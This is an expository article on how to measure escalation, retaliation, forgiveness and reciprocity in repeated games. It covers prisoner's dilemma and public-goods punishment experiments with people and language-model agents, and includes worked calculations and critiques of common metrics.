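# Measuring escalation, de-escalation and forgiveness in repeated games between agents

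## The games, and what a cooperation rate leaves out

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice many times, and each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long used such games to study conflict and cooperation, and AI researchers now use them to study language models too. When the agents can harm each other, much depends on what happens after the first harmful act. The injured agent may let it pass, hit back, hit back harder, keep hitting back for a long time, or make peace. Escalation, de-escalation and forgiveness are names for parts of that behaviour, and measuring them takes more than counting how often an agent cooperates.

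Counting is still common practice. The cooperation rate is the number of rounds in which an agent cooperated, divided by the number of rounds it played. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) gives it as

$$p_c = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbb{I}(\text{action}_i = \text{cooperate})$$

where $r$ is the number of rounds and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a cooperative move and 0 for any other, and calls it the study's most important metric. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people by their average cooperation and by its course over 100 rounds, using ten-round rolling averages in the figures to reduce round-to-round variation. But a reply to a harmful act is round-to-round variation, and a ten-round average blurs it.

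Two imaginary agents each play ten rounds against the same scripted opponent, a program that follows a fixed rule. C is the cooperative move and D, short for "defect", is the harmful one.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| First agent | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Second agent | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C |

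Two agents each cooperate in eight rounds out of ten. The first defects twice, each time right after its opponent defected. The second keeps cooperating after both of its opponent's defections, but defects twice right after its opponent cooperated. The first agent defects only in retaliation and the second only when unprovoked, yet both have a cooperation rate of 80%, because the rate counts cooperative moves regardless of their order.

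### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The two letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, defines the game by the ranking of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect alone (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (S). A second condition, R > (S + T)/2, makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the most common values for T, R, P and S. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the same values for tournaments between language models and fixed rules.

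| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | CC: 3 for the agent, 3 for the other | CD: 0 and 5 |
| **Agent defects** | DC: 5 and 0 | DD: 1 and 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 5 against 3 or 1 against 0, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a repeated game, a defection now can lower a player's later payoffs, by an amount that depends on how likely the game is to continue. Axelrod showed that against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, nobody can do better than to play it too, provided that each round counts for at least a fraction $w$ of the one before, where $w$ is the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the usual payoffs those are 1/2 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. Payne and Alloui-Cros ended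 a match after any given round with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament, and capped every match at 30 rounds. The chance of another round was therefore about 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. At 0.25, a defection is poor evidence of a hostile disposition, since the payoffs alone are reason enough to defect.

Each round leaves an agent with one of the four one-round histories in the table: CC, CD, DC or DD, with its own move written first. The two agents above have the same totals, with CC six times, CD twice and DC twice. Both earn 28 points, and the opponent earns 28 against each of them. The agents differ in how they move after a given history. After CD, where the opponent has just exploited the agent, the first agent cooperated zero times out of two and the second twice out of two. After CC, the first cooperated five times out of five and the second three times out of five.

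Some recent work on language models reports behaviour in this conditional form. *SODE* (2026) computes an agent's cooperation separately for each of the four histories. *CoopEval* (2026) shows how often a model chose each action after each action of its co-player. This breakdown is coarser because it combines CD and DD, so it counts a model's first response to a betrayal together with its choice in the tenth round of mutual defection.

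### Three rules, and noise

Researchers use a few fixed rules both as opponents and as benchmarks. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) explains that with a fixed rule every model faces the same opponent, so differences between models cannot come from opponents that adapted differently. Besides tit-for-tat, the two rules that matter most here are grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects, and generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections go unanswered. The generous version in Payne and Alloui-Cros cooperates after 10% of defections. All three rules cooperate in the first round, and each can then be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

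| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

(The row for grim trigger holds only if nobody makes a mistake, because the rule responds to the other player's first defection, however long ago that was.) Payne and Alloui-Cros call the 10% a chance of "forgiving". They use the word for two different acts, letting a first defection pass and making peace after retaliating.

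Even for a rule this simple, the cooperation rate depends on the timing of the provocation, the harmful act to which the agent may reply. Suppose the opponent defects once in ten rounds. If it defects in round 9, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in round 10, and both have a cooperation rate of 90%. If it defects in round 3, tit-for-tat still cooperates in 90% of rounds, but grim trigger cooperates in only 30%. From the first game alone, an experimenter could not distinguish grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, from tit-for-tat.

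Players can also make random errors in carrying out a choice, which Wu and Axelrod (1995) call noise. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used a "trembling hand" to add noise to games between language models, flipping each intended move with probability 0.1. Over 30 rounds with two players, this flips about six of the 60 moves.

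A single error can do lasting damage. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and noise turns A's move in round 4 into a defection. In round 5 B copies the defection while A copies B's cooperation, and in round 6 they swap. Axelrod notes that this echo can continue indefinitely. Each player now cooperates half the time and averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another error can break the pattern, and that error is as likely to produce unbroken mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Grim trigger is even more fragile. Its partner may intend to cooperate every time, but with a flip probability of 0.1 the chance of ten rounds without a visible defection is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To repair tit-for-tat, Wu and Axelrod consider adding either generosity or contrition, which means not retaliating when the other player's defection was a response to one's own mistake.

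Noise complicates measurement because a recorded defection may not have been intended. Researchers who program the error can log both the intended and the executed move, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues did. They also report the probability of a return to cooperation after mutual defection, alongside the cooperation rate. Noise is also useful because it produces provocations that neither player planned, which an experimenter can also produce by forcing a move.

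### From a yes-or-no choice to a graded one

The payoff table fixes the size of a defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A defection takes 3 points from a cooperating partner (from 3 down to 0) and 4 from a defecting one (from 5 down to 1), and the agent cannot choose to take 1 or 10 instead. A reply meant as severe punishment therefore looks the same as a token one. The only way to retaliate more strongly is to defect for more rounds. Gradual, another of the rules in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, does this by answering a defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed so far. The motive for a defection is also unclear, because defecting raises the agent's own payoff for that round. A defection that follows the opponent's defection might be revenge or self-protection, or the agent might have defected anyway.

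The public goods game with a punishment stage, which economists use to study free riding, lets a player choose the size of the harm and gives no immediate profit for inflicting it. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, gave each of four players 20 units per period and let them decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it out equally, so a unit in the pot brought the group 1.6 but its contributor only 0.4. Player $i$, contributing $c_i$, had at that point earned

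$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{h=1}^{4} c_h .$$

If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

In the punishment stage that follows, players see one another's contributions and may assign punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 unit and the target 3, a fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 3. Four points would cost the punisher 4 units and the free rider 12, which is the amount the free rider gained by not contributing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models punish at the same ratio in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

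In *On the Design of Peer Punishment Experiments*, the economist Marco Casari inverts the fraction to get a fine-to-fee ratio (3 in this case) and argues that experimenters should keep it constant. He mainly criticizes the influential design that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, in which each punishment point removes 10% of the target's earnings. With the payoffs above, a first point costing 1 unit takes 4.4 from the lone free rider, 3.2 from a member of a fully cooperative group, and only 0.8 from a lone contributor among free riders. People buy more punishment when it costs less. So if free riders receive more of it, that may be because they cause more anger or because each unit spent on punishing them takes more away. Percentages also make replies hard to measure, because two points given in return for two points can do much more or much less harm than the original two.

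A single punishment stage does not show how players respond to being punished. The early experiments deliberately made it difficult to respond, since a player who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them. Kamei and Putterman explain in *In Broad Daylight* that players in those experiments did not learn who had punished them, and that experimenters changed the identification numbers every period to discourage vendettas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise gave their models new identifiers each round.

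Counter-punishment is retaliation against someone for having punished you, so the punished player must know who did it and get another chance to act. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage in which players learned how many points each of the others had assigned to them and could then buy points against only their own punishers. They could assign from 0 to 10 points, so a reply could be smaller than the punishment, equal to it or larger, at least in points, since Nikiforakis kept the 10% rule and its drawback. Engelmann and Nikiforakis kept identities fixed and opened a new punishment stage for as long as anyone went on punishing and could still do so, which made feuds possible within a single period.

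Without a dedicated stage for responding to punishment, a punished player has to wait until the next period's punishment stage to respond. By then everyone has made a new contribution decision, so, as Kamei and Putterman point out, an observer can't tell whether the player is punishing others for last period's punishment or for low contributions this period.

In this game the counterpart of the cooperation rate is the average contribution, which is calculated only from the first stage. If all four members of a group contribute their full 20 units and two of them then assign each other four points, each of the two pays 4, loses 12 and ends the period with 16. The average contribution is still the highest possible, even though these two members end with less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

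### A twelve-turn record

Without the contributions, the punishment stage is small enough to work through by hand. Two agents, A and B, take turns assigning each other between 0 and 10 points. Each point reduces the mover's payoff by 1 unit and the target's by 3. Taking turns makes replies easier to identify because every mover after the first has just seen what the other did, whereas two simultaneous defections cannot be replies to each other. The experimenter imposes the first move, 2 points from B against A, and the agents choose the rest. The record below is invented for the purpose of calculation.

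| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover | B (forced) | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Points assigned | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units the target loses | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A assigns 12 points and B assigns 17, including the 2 that B did not choose. Counting what each paid and lost, A ends 63 units down and B ends 53 down. If a zero counts as cooperation, A cooperates in three of its six moves (50%) and B in one of its five free moves (20%). A's cooperation rate would be the same if it had played its three zeros first and its 6 last.

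The following quantities all depend on the order of the moves. Responsiveness is how much an agent's harm, or its chance of doing harm, rises with the harm it has just received. The retaliation ratio is the size of the reply divided by the size of the provocation, in the same unit. Escalation is an increase in the severity of harm over successive replies, so an agent can retaliate every time without escalating. A feud is an unbroken run of at least three acts of mutual retaliation, and the stopping hazard is the chance that an ongoing feud ends at the next opportunity to reply. Leniency is not retaliating against a first harmful act. Forgiveness is returning to cooperation after having retaliated. Time to reconciliation is the time until former opponents make friendly or cooperative contact, counted only if the contact comes sooner than it would have without the conflict. Unilateral de-escalation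 is a reduction in harm by one agent that the other's last move did not invite.

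## How strongly retaliation responds to punishment received

To measure responsiveness, an experimenter compares what an agent does after someone harms it with what it does after nobody has. If the agent can only choose whether to harm, responsiveness is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{harms} \mid \text{just harmed}) - \Pr(\text{harms} \mid \text{not just harmed})$$

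If the agent also chooses how much harm to do, responsiveness is the slope $b$ of a straight line through its moves,

$$h_t = a + b\,r_{t-1}$$

where $h_t$ is the harm it does on turn $t$ and $r_{t-1}$ is the harm it received on the turn before.

The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that either never attacks or always does, so the first probability means little by itself. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social behaviour, includes both the difference (in terms of cooperation) and a "retaliation rate", the chance of defecting after the opponent defected, which is 100% for an agent that always defects. In *CoopEval*, language models' defection rates rose to between 80% and 100% against co-players that had defected in the previous round. How responsive the models were depends on how often they defected against co-players that had not. *Large language models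 converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports both probabilities for each model and uses them to sort the models into four types. It calls cooperation after an opponent's defection "forgiveness", whether or not the model had retaliated first.

### The two measures on the twelve-turn record

In the record of A and B, eleven turns follow another turn. Eight of these follow an attack, and the mover attacked in six of them. The other three follow a turn without an attack, and the mover attacked in one of them, turn 9. The difference in attack rates is 6/8 − 1/3, or 0.42.

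A's slope is calculated from its six pairs of points received and points given, which are (2, 3), (4, 6), (6, 3), (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0). The averages are 2.83 received and 2 given. The products of each pair's deviations from these averages add up to 14, and the squared deviations of the points received add up to 20.83. The slope is 14/20.83, or 0.67, so A gives about two thirds of a point more for each extra point it receives. The intercept $a$ is 2 − 0.67 × 2.83, or 0.10. The same steps for B's five free moves give a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of 1.00.

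| | Attacks after an attack | Attacks after no attack | Difference | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The intercept is the harm to expect from an agent that has just received none. A's is close to zero. B's comes from turns 9 and 11, when A had just given nothing and B gave 2 points and then 0, an average of 1. The intercept is usually read as unprovoked harm, but it rules out provocation only on the previous move. B's 2 points on turn 9 could be late revenge for the 3 points A gave on turn 6, which a line based only on the previous turn would count as unprovoked.

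A is more responsive than B by the difference but less responsive by the slope. Neither ranking is very reliable with so few moves. A moved after a peaceful turn only once, and if it had attacked then, its difference would have been −0.40 instead of 0.60.

The bottom row is also misleading, because its pooled difference of 0.42 is lower than either agent's own. B attacks more readily than A in both situations, and it made two of the three moves that followed no attack but only three of the eight that followed one. Pooling therefore raises the baseline attack rate more than the rate after an attack. It is safer to calculate responsiveness for each agent and then average the results.

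### Apparent retaliation

Agents that ignore each other can still produce a high correlation between harm received and harm given, a large difference, or a steep slope, so none of these proves retaliation.

Suppose an agent repeats its own last move 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time, whatever its partner does. The partner plays tit-for-tat, so the partner's last move copies the agent's move from two rounds ago. The agent's current move matches that earlier move if the agent has since repeated twice or switched twice, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The agent therefore defects 82% of the time after the partner defects and 18% of the time after the partner cooperates. The difference between these rates is 0.64, although only the partner is responding to the other's moves.

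Two agents can also look retaliatory because they react to the same event. For example, an environment might alternate between long good spells and equally long bad spells, perhaps because resources run short. Each agent attacks with probability 0.8 in a bad spell and 0.1 in a good one, and ignores the other. Because an attack by B is a sign of a bad spell, A attacks with probability 0.72 after B attacked and 0.23 after B did not, a difference of 0.49 even though neither agent retaliates.

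### Reciprocity, persistence and matching

The first of these problems has a partial remedy in the four one-round histories. Write $p_{CD}$ for an agent's chance of cooperating after it cooperated and its partner defected, and so on for the other three. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, split the four probabilities into an overall level and three contrasts:

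$$\text{reciprocity} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{CC}+p_{DC})-(p_{CD}+p_{DD})\right]$$

$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})\right]$$

$$\text{matching} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{CC}+p_{DD})-(p_{CD}+p_{DC})\right]$$

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, averaged over the agent's own last move. Persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move, averaged over the partner's. Matching is the tendency to cooperate after both players made the same move and to defect after they made different ones. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two. The agent that repeats itself 90% of the time scores 0.8 on persistence and 0 on reciprocity, so its apparent retaliation disappears. Grim trigger scores 0.5 on all three.

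The remedy works less well for the agents in good and bad spells. Their estimated reciprocity is still about 0.33, because the partner's last move contains information about the spell that the agent's own last move doesn't. To remove the effect of a shared cause, the experimenter has to measure the cause or impose the provocation.

Han and colleagues had each of five commercial language models play 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games against a copy of itself. The last column below adds reciprocity and matching for a later comparison.

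| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | Reciprocity + matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 | −0.180 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 | 0.196 |

All five models followed their own last move more than their partner's. The margin was slight for Claude, at 0.046 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.092. Qwen's reciprocity was negative, meaning it cooperated a little more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

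Part of the persistence may come from the design. Each agent received a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish, and the contrasts pool games across personas. If a model always cooperated under one persona and always defected under the other, its persistence in the pooled data would be 1, even if its moves never depended on its previous ones. Qwen came fairly close to this. Depending on the size of the payoffs, it cooperated 68 or 91 percentage points more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one. The direction is odd, and the researchers could not explain it. They describe both Qwen and Grok as moving between unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. For those two models, high persistence may mostly show that each game had a fixed level of cooperation from the start. The personas cannot as easily explain the low reciprocity, because the experimenters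 balanced them so that an agent's own persona carried no information about its partner's.

Han and colleagues also warn against testing whether an agent holds a grudge by comparing only the two histories in which the players made different choices. The difference $p_{CD} - p_{DC}$ equals persistence minus reciprocity. For Grok it is about 0.50. Someone who read this as a reciprocity score would wrongly conclude that Grok rewards betrayal, when its reciprocity is positive.

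*SODE* uses a different pair of histories. Its "cooperation drop" is $p_{CC} - p_{CD}$, the fall in cooperation when a partner defects on an agent that cooperated. Holding the agent's own move fixed at C removes the effect of persistence, and the drop equals the reciprocity contrast plus the matching contrast. The drop leaves out everything an agent does after its own defections, so it is 1 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

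*SODE* had five small open-weight models play 30-round games against four scripted opponents, each of which cooperated with set probabilities that depended on the last round. Two opponents were extortionate, and the harsher one cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and never after the model defected. The other two were generous, always cooperating after the model cooperated and sometimes after it defected. Three of the models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Their probability of cooperating was lower after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, with a drop of 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, 0.47 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other two were ordinary instruction-tuned models, with drops of 0.14 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, which means Llama cooperated more after a betrayal.

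*SODE* summarizes this as a contrast between reasoning models, whose average drop was 0.49, and instruction-tuned models, whose average drop was −0.07. But Olmo is a reasoning model, and its drop is smaller than Gemma's. Reporting one drop per model also doesn't separate responses to punishment from responses to unprovoked defection. A generous opponent defected only after the model had defected, so its defections were punishment, but an extortionate opponent also defected unprovoked.

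The researchers then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the game. Qwen3-8B's response to betrayal barely changed, with a drop of 0.93 without the reminder and 0.91 with it. The group table shows the drop for reasoning models going from 0.49 to 0.91 because the second figure covers only Qwen3-8B. The reminder widened the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones from 0.53 to 0.80.

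On *SODE*'s measure, Qwen3-8B has a drop of 0.93, while the much larger Qwen3 235B in the other experiment has a drop of −0.18. The two experiments differed in model size, opponents, personas and the wording of the game, and any of these could explain the gap.

### What changes the response in people

Psychologists can avoid most of the trouble with correlations by fixing the provocations in advance. In *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018) had 103 men play a rigged reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. Before each of 84 trials, a participant chose how much money, from 0 to 100 cents, the opponent would lose if the participant won. When the participant lost, he saw how much the "opponent" had taken from him, which the experimenters had mostly set at 0–20 or 80–100 cents. Neither side kept the money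 it took, and taking it cost nothing.

A participant's own behaviour had almost no influence on what he received, so his habits could not create a false slope. An older task, the Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm, lacks this protection. After a participant attacks or defends himself, the program usually suspends provocations for a while, so more aggressive participants receive fewer of them.

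For each man, the researchers estimated an intercept and a slope on the last provocation, along with the effects of time and of having won or lost. About half the men had received testosterone gel and the rest a placebo. The average slope was 0.09 in the placebo group and 0.18 in the testosterone group, and both intervals excluded zero. The effect of severity was therefore modest, since a provocation of 100 cents instead of none added 9 cents to the next deduction in the placebo group and 18 cents in the testosterone group. The intercepts did not differ detectably between the groups. On this evidence, testosterone made men respond more to provocation without making them more aggressive overall, which a simple average of their deductions would not have shown.

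Men in the testosterone group also took about 8 cents more after losing a trial than after winning one, beyond the effect of the amount. Since provocations came only with losses, the experiment can't show how much of this was a response to the opponent and how much was irritation at losing.

Retaliation in that game was free and safe, but it is riskier against a partner who can punish more severely. Among cleaner fish, which work in pairs, the larger males chase females that cheat, and the females never retaliate. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) tested whether 120 students would show the same restraint. In each of 50 rounds, two players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds, and whoever chose the shorter time earned a bonus. Each could then pay 1 unit to punish the other,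 which took 6 units from the other player if the punisher was "strong" and 1 unit if the punisher was "weak".

To isolate retaliation, the researchers kept only the cases in which a player had cooperated less than the partner in two consecutive rounds. A player who punished in the second of those rounds could hardly have been punishing the partner for cooperating too little. The researchers then compared players whose partner had punished them in the first round with players whose partner had not. The odds of punishing the partner in the second round were about 15 times as high for players who had been punished, with an interval from roughly 6 to 37. Players therefore retaliated even when they had been punished for cooperating less than the partner, which the researchers class as justified punishment.

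Strong players punished more cooperative partners more often than weak players did, whether or not they had just received punishment. In the terms used above, strength raised the intercept. Its effect on responsiveness was unclear, because the interval ran from about a fifth of the weak players' response to more than six times it. Whether the two players were equal in strength made no clear difference either. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, with all-or-nothing cooperation, weak players retaliated more against strong partners than against weak ones.

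A sixfold difference in the fine had no clear effect on retaliation, but severity may still matter. A player who had lost 6 units to a strong partner also risked losing 6 more by retaliating, so more anger and more fear could have cancelled out, and the design cannot separate the two. The measure also misses a third response, sitting out a round, which weak players were more likely to choose after a strong partner had punished them.

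Bone and colleagues examined only justified punishment, so they could not test whether people retaliate less when they deserved the punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025) could make that comparison in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. At the University of York, groups of four played a 15-period public goods game with a punishment stage and then a counter-punishment stage, both at a fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 3. In some groups each player was a single student, and in others each was a team of three that chatted before deciding. The researchers called a punishment pro-social if its target had contributed less than the group average, and anti-social otherwise.

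| Average loss to counter-punishment | Pro-social punishers | Anti-social punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1.93 | 2.93 |
| Teams | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| All | 1.87 | 2.63 |

Kamei and Tabero conclude that the two kinds of punisher received similarly strong counter-punishment, since none of the gaps between them was significant at the 5% level. This doesn't show that the responses were equal. Individuals counter-punished pro-social punishers about a third less, and 12 groups of individuals are too few to rule out a real difference of that size. Teams counter-punished pro-social punishers more. These figures are averages of harm done, not adjusted for how much punishment each player had received. The experiment also has no baseline for calculating a difference or an intercept, because the rules allowed only players who had received punishment to act in the last stage.

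The team chats offer rare evidence of why teams counter-punish. Two coders checked them for a list of possible motives, and of the motives the researchers tested, only emotion predicted the number of counter-punishment points. Teams whose members proposed hitting back for an emotional reason assigned about 0.8 points more, and the researchers conclude that emotion alone drives counter-punishment. The evidence for ruling out other motives is thin. There were only 69 decisions, and in 47 of them the team assigned no points. The analysis left out any motive on which the coders agreed too little, including the wish to prevent future punishment. Apart from emotion, the only motive specific to counter-punishment that the researchers tested was reluctance to pay the cost. The emotion code also applied only when a team member suggested counter-punishing, so some link with actually doing it was almost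 guaranteed.

In the reaction-time game, anger rose most over the session in men who took more money overall and in men whose deductions grew with time. How steeply a man's deductions rose with provocation did not predict his change in anger. Wagels and colleagues measured anger only before and after the whole task, so they could have missed brief anger after each large deduction.

Neither experiment recorded why people thought they had been harmed. The fictitious opponent gave no reasons, and the coders' list for the York chats had no entry for a team's view of why another team had punished it. One player may take a 3-point fine as a fair warning while another takes it as spite, but a slope on points received counts both fines as the same provocation.

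## How large the reply is compared with the provocation

A slope shows how an agent's replies change as provocations get bigger, but not whether any particular reply was bigger than the act that prompted it. The retaliation ratio does show this. If an agent receives $r_{t-1}$ and replies with $h_t$, in the same unit, the ratio, its logarithm and the simple difference are

$$q_t = \frac{h_t}{r_{t-1}}, \qquad \ln q_t = \ln h_t - \ln r_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = h_t - r_{t-1}$$

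When a reply is larger than the provocation, the ratio is above 1, and the logarithm and the difference are above 0. The values for the free moves in the twelve-turn record are as follows.

| Turn | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Received | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
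| Given | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none | none |
| Logarithm | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | none | none | none | none | none |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A's ratios are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. A hit back harder twice, then at half strength, then not at all.

The logarithm is useful for averaging. If one reply doubles the provocation and the next halves it, severity is back where it started. The logarithms of the two ratios average 0, which reflects this, but the ratios themselves average 1.25. Logarithms can also be added along a chain of replies to measure escalation over the whole chain. From turn 2 to turn 7 they sum to 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5, because the 2 points that the experimenter forced on A had become 3 points by turn 7.

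The ratio of reply to provocation is undefined when the provocation is zero, as on turn 9, when B gave 2 points after A had given none. Dropping such moves removes B's least provoked attack from the data. Adding a small constant to both numbers avoids dividing by zero, but the result then depends heavily on the constant, since (2 + 1)/(0 + 1) is 3 and (2 + 0.1)/(0 + 0.1) is 21. The logarithm of the ratio is also undefined when the reply is zero, so an average of logarithms leaves out turns 8 and 10, when A declined to retaliate. The difference between reply and provocation is defined in all of these cases.

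An average ratio should also state which replies it covers. A's three acts of retaliation average 1.17, but its five replies to harm average 0.70, because the two without retaliation count as zero. The higher figure measures how strongly A retaliates when it does, while the lower one also reflects how often it retaliates.

The 10-point maximum can hide how much an agent wants to escalate. An agent that wants to return 1.5 times what it received can give only 10 points in reply to 8, a ratio of 1.25, and only 10 in reply to 10, a ratio of 1. The falling ratio makes its replies seem to soften as the conflict gets worse.

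Even well below the maximum, the ratio can fall as provocations get larger, without any change in the agent's rule. The straight line for B in the previous section predicts a reply of 1.00 point plus 0.83 points for each point received. That gives a ratio of 1.83 after a provocation of 1 point, 1 after 6 points and 0.93 after 10. B would seem to escalate in an experiment with small provocations and to show restraint in one with large provocations. Comparing two agents by their ratios is fair only if they faced provocations of similar size.

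The result can also depend on whether harm means the cost to the sender or the loss to the target. On turn 4 A gave 2 points more than it had received, which is 2 units of cost or 6 units of loss. A's ratio is 1.5 either way, because both agents punish at the same fee-to-fine ratio. The two measures would differ in the experiment by Bone and colleagues, where strong players did six times as much damage as weak ones for the same cost. A weak player who answers a strong partner's punishment with one of equal cost has a ratio of 1 by cost and 1/6 by loss. Cost is a better guide to what the player would sacrifice to retaliate, and loss is a better guide to what the partner has to respond to. Dividing a cost by a loss, or a loss by a cost, is a mistake. A's first reply would have a ratio of 0.5 if an analyst divided what A paid by what A had lost, and 4.5 if they divided what B lost by what B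 had paid.

### Matching without growth

People can respond to harm with similar harm without the conflict escalating. McCurry, May and Donaldson (2024), in *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, had 52 romantic couples play a reaction-time game face to face for 30 rounds. The winner of each round chose the volume of a two-second noise blast for the loser, from level 1 (75 decibels) to level 8 (110 decibels). The level of each blast correlated with that of the previous one (0.44), but levels did not rise over the game (the correlation between round and blast level was 0.03). The researchers had expected partners to answer each blast with a slightly louder one.

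The researchers also calculated the difference between each blast and the partner's last one. Players went above the partner's last level 46% of the time, below it 39%, and matched it 15%. These percentages are weak evidence, because two players who ignored each other and picked levels from 1 to 8 at random would go above 44% of the time, below 44%, and match 12%. The correlation more strongly suggests that players were responding to each other.

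Within couples, the more often one partner went above the other's last blast, the more often the other went below (correlation −0.87). McCurry and colleagues interpret this as an asymmetry in the partners' tendency to escalate, but most of the correlation is probably arithmetic. If one partner always chooses 6 and the other always chooses 4, the first "escalates" by 2 every time and the second "de-escalates" by 2, although neither responds to the other. When players alternate, their differences must add up to the last blast minus the first, so if the conflict doesn't grow overall, one partner's positive differences must cancel the other's negative ones.

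The scale illustrates the problem of units again. Each level adds 5 decibels, and because decibels are logarithmic, each step roughly triples the power of the sound. Someone who always answered one level higher would be adding a constant number of levels but multiplying the sound power by about three.

Blasts were louder when the players looked angry or disgusted. When winners could choose the loudness without a pause, they averaged 3.4 if neither player's face showed strong negative emotion and 6.2 if both did, though the second figure comes from only 29 of 347 trials. In other groups, winners had to wait 5, 10 or 15 seconds before choosing. On trials where the winner showed strong negative emotion, the average was 5.6 without a wait and 3.7 with one. On the other trials, the wait made no detectable difference. The size of a reply can therefore depend on how soon a person has to make it,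 and two experiments with different delays could find different ratios for the same people.

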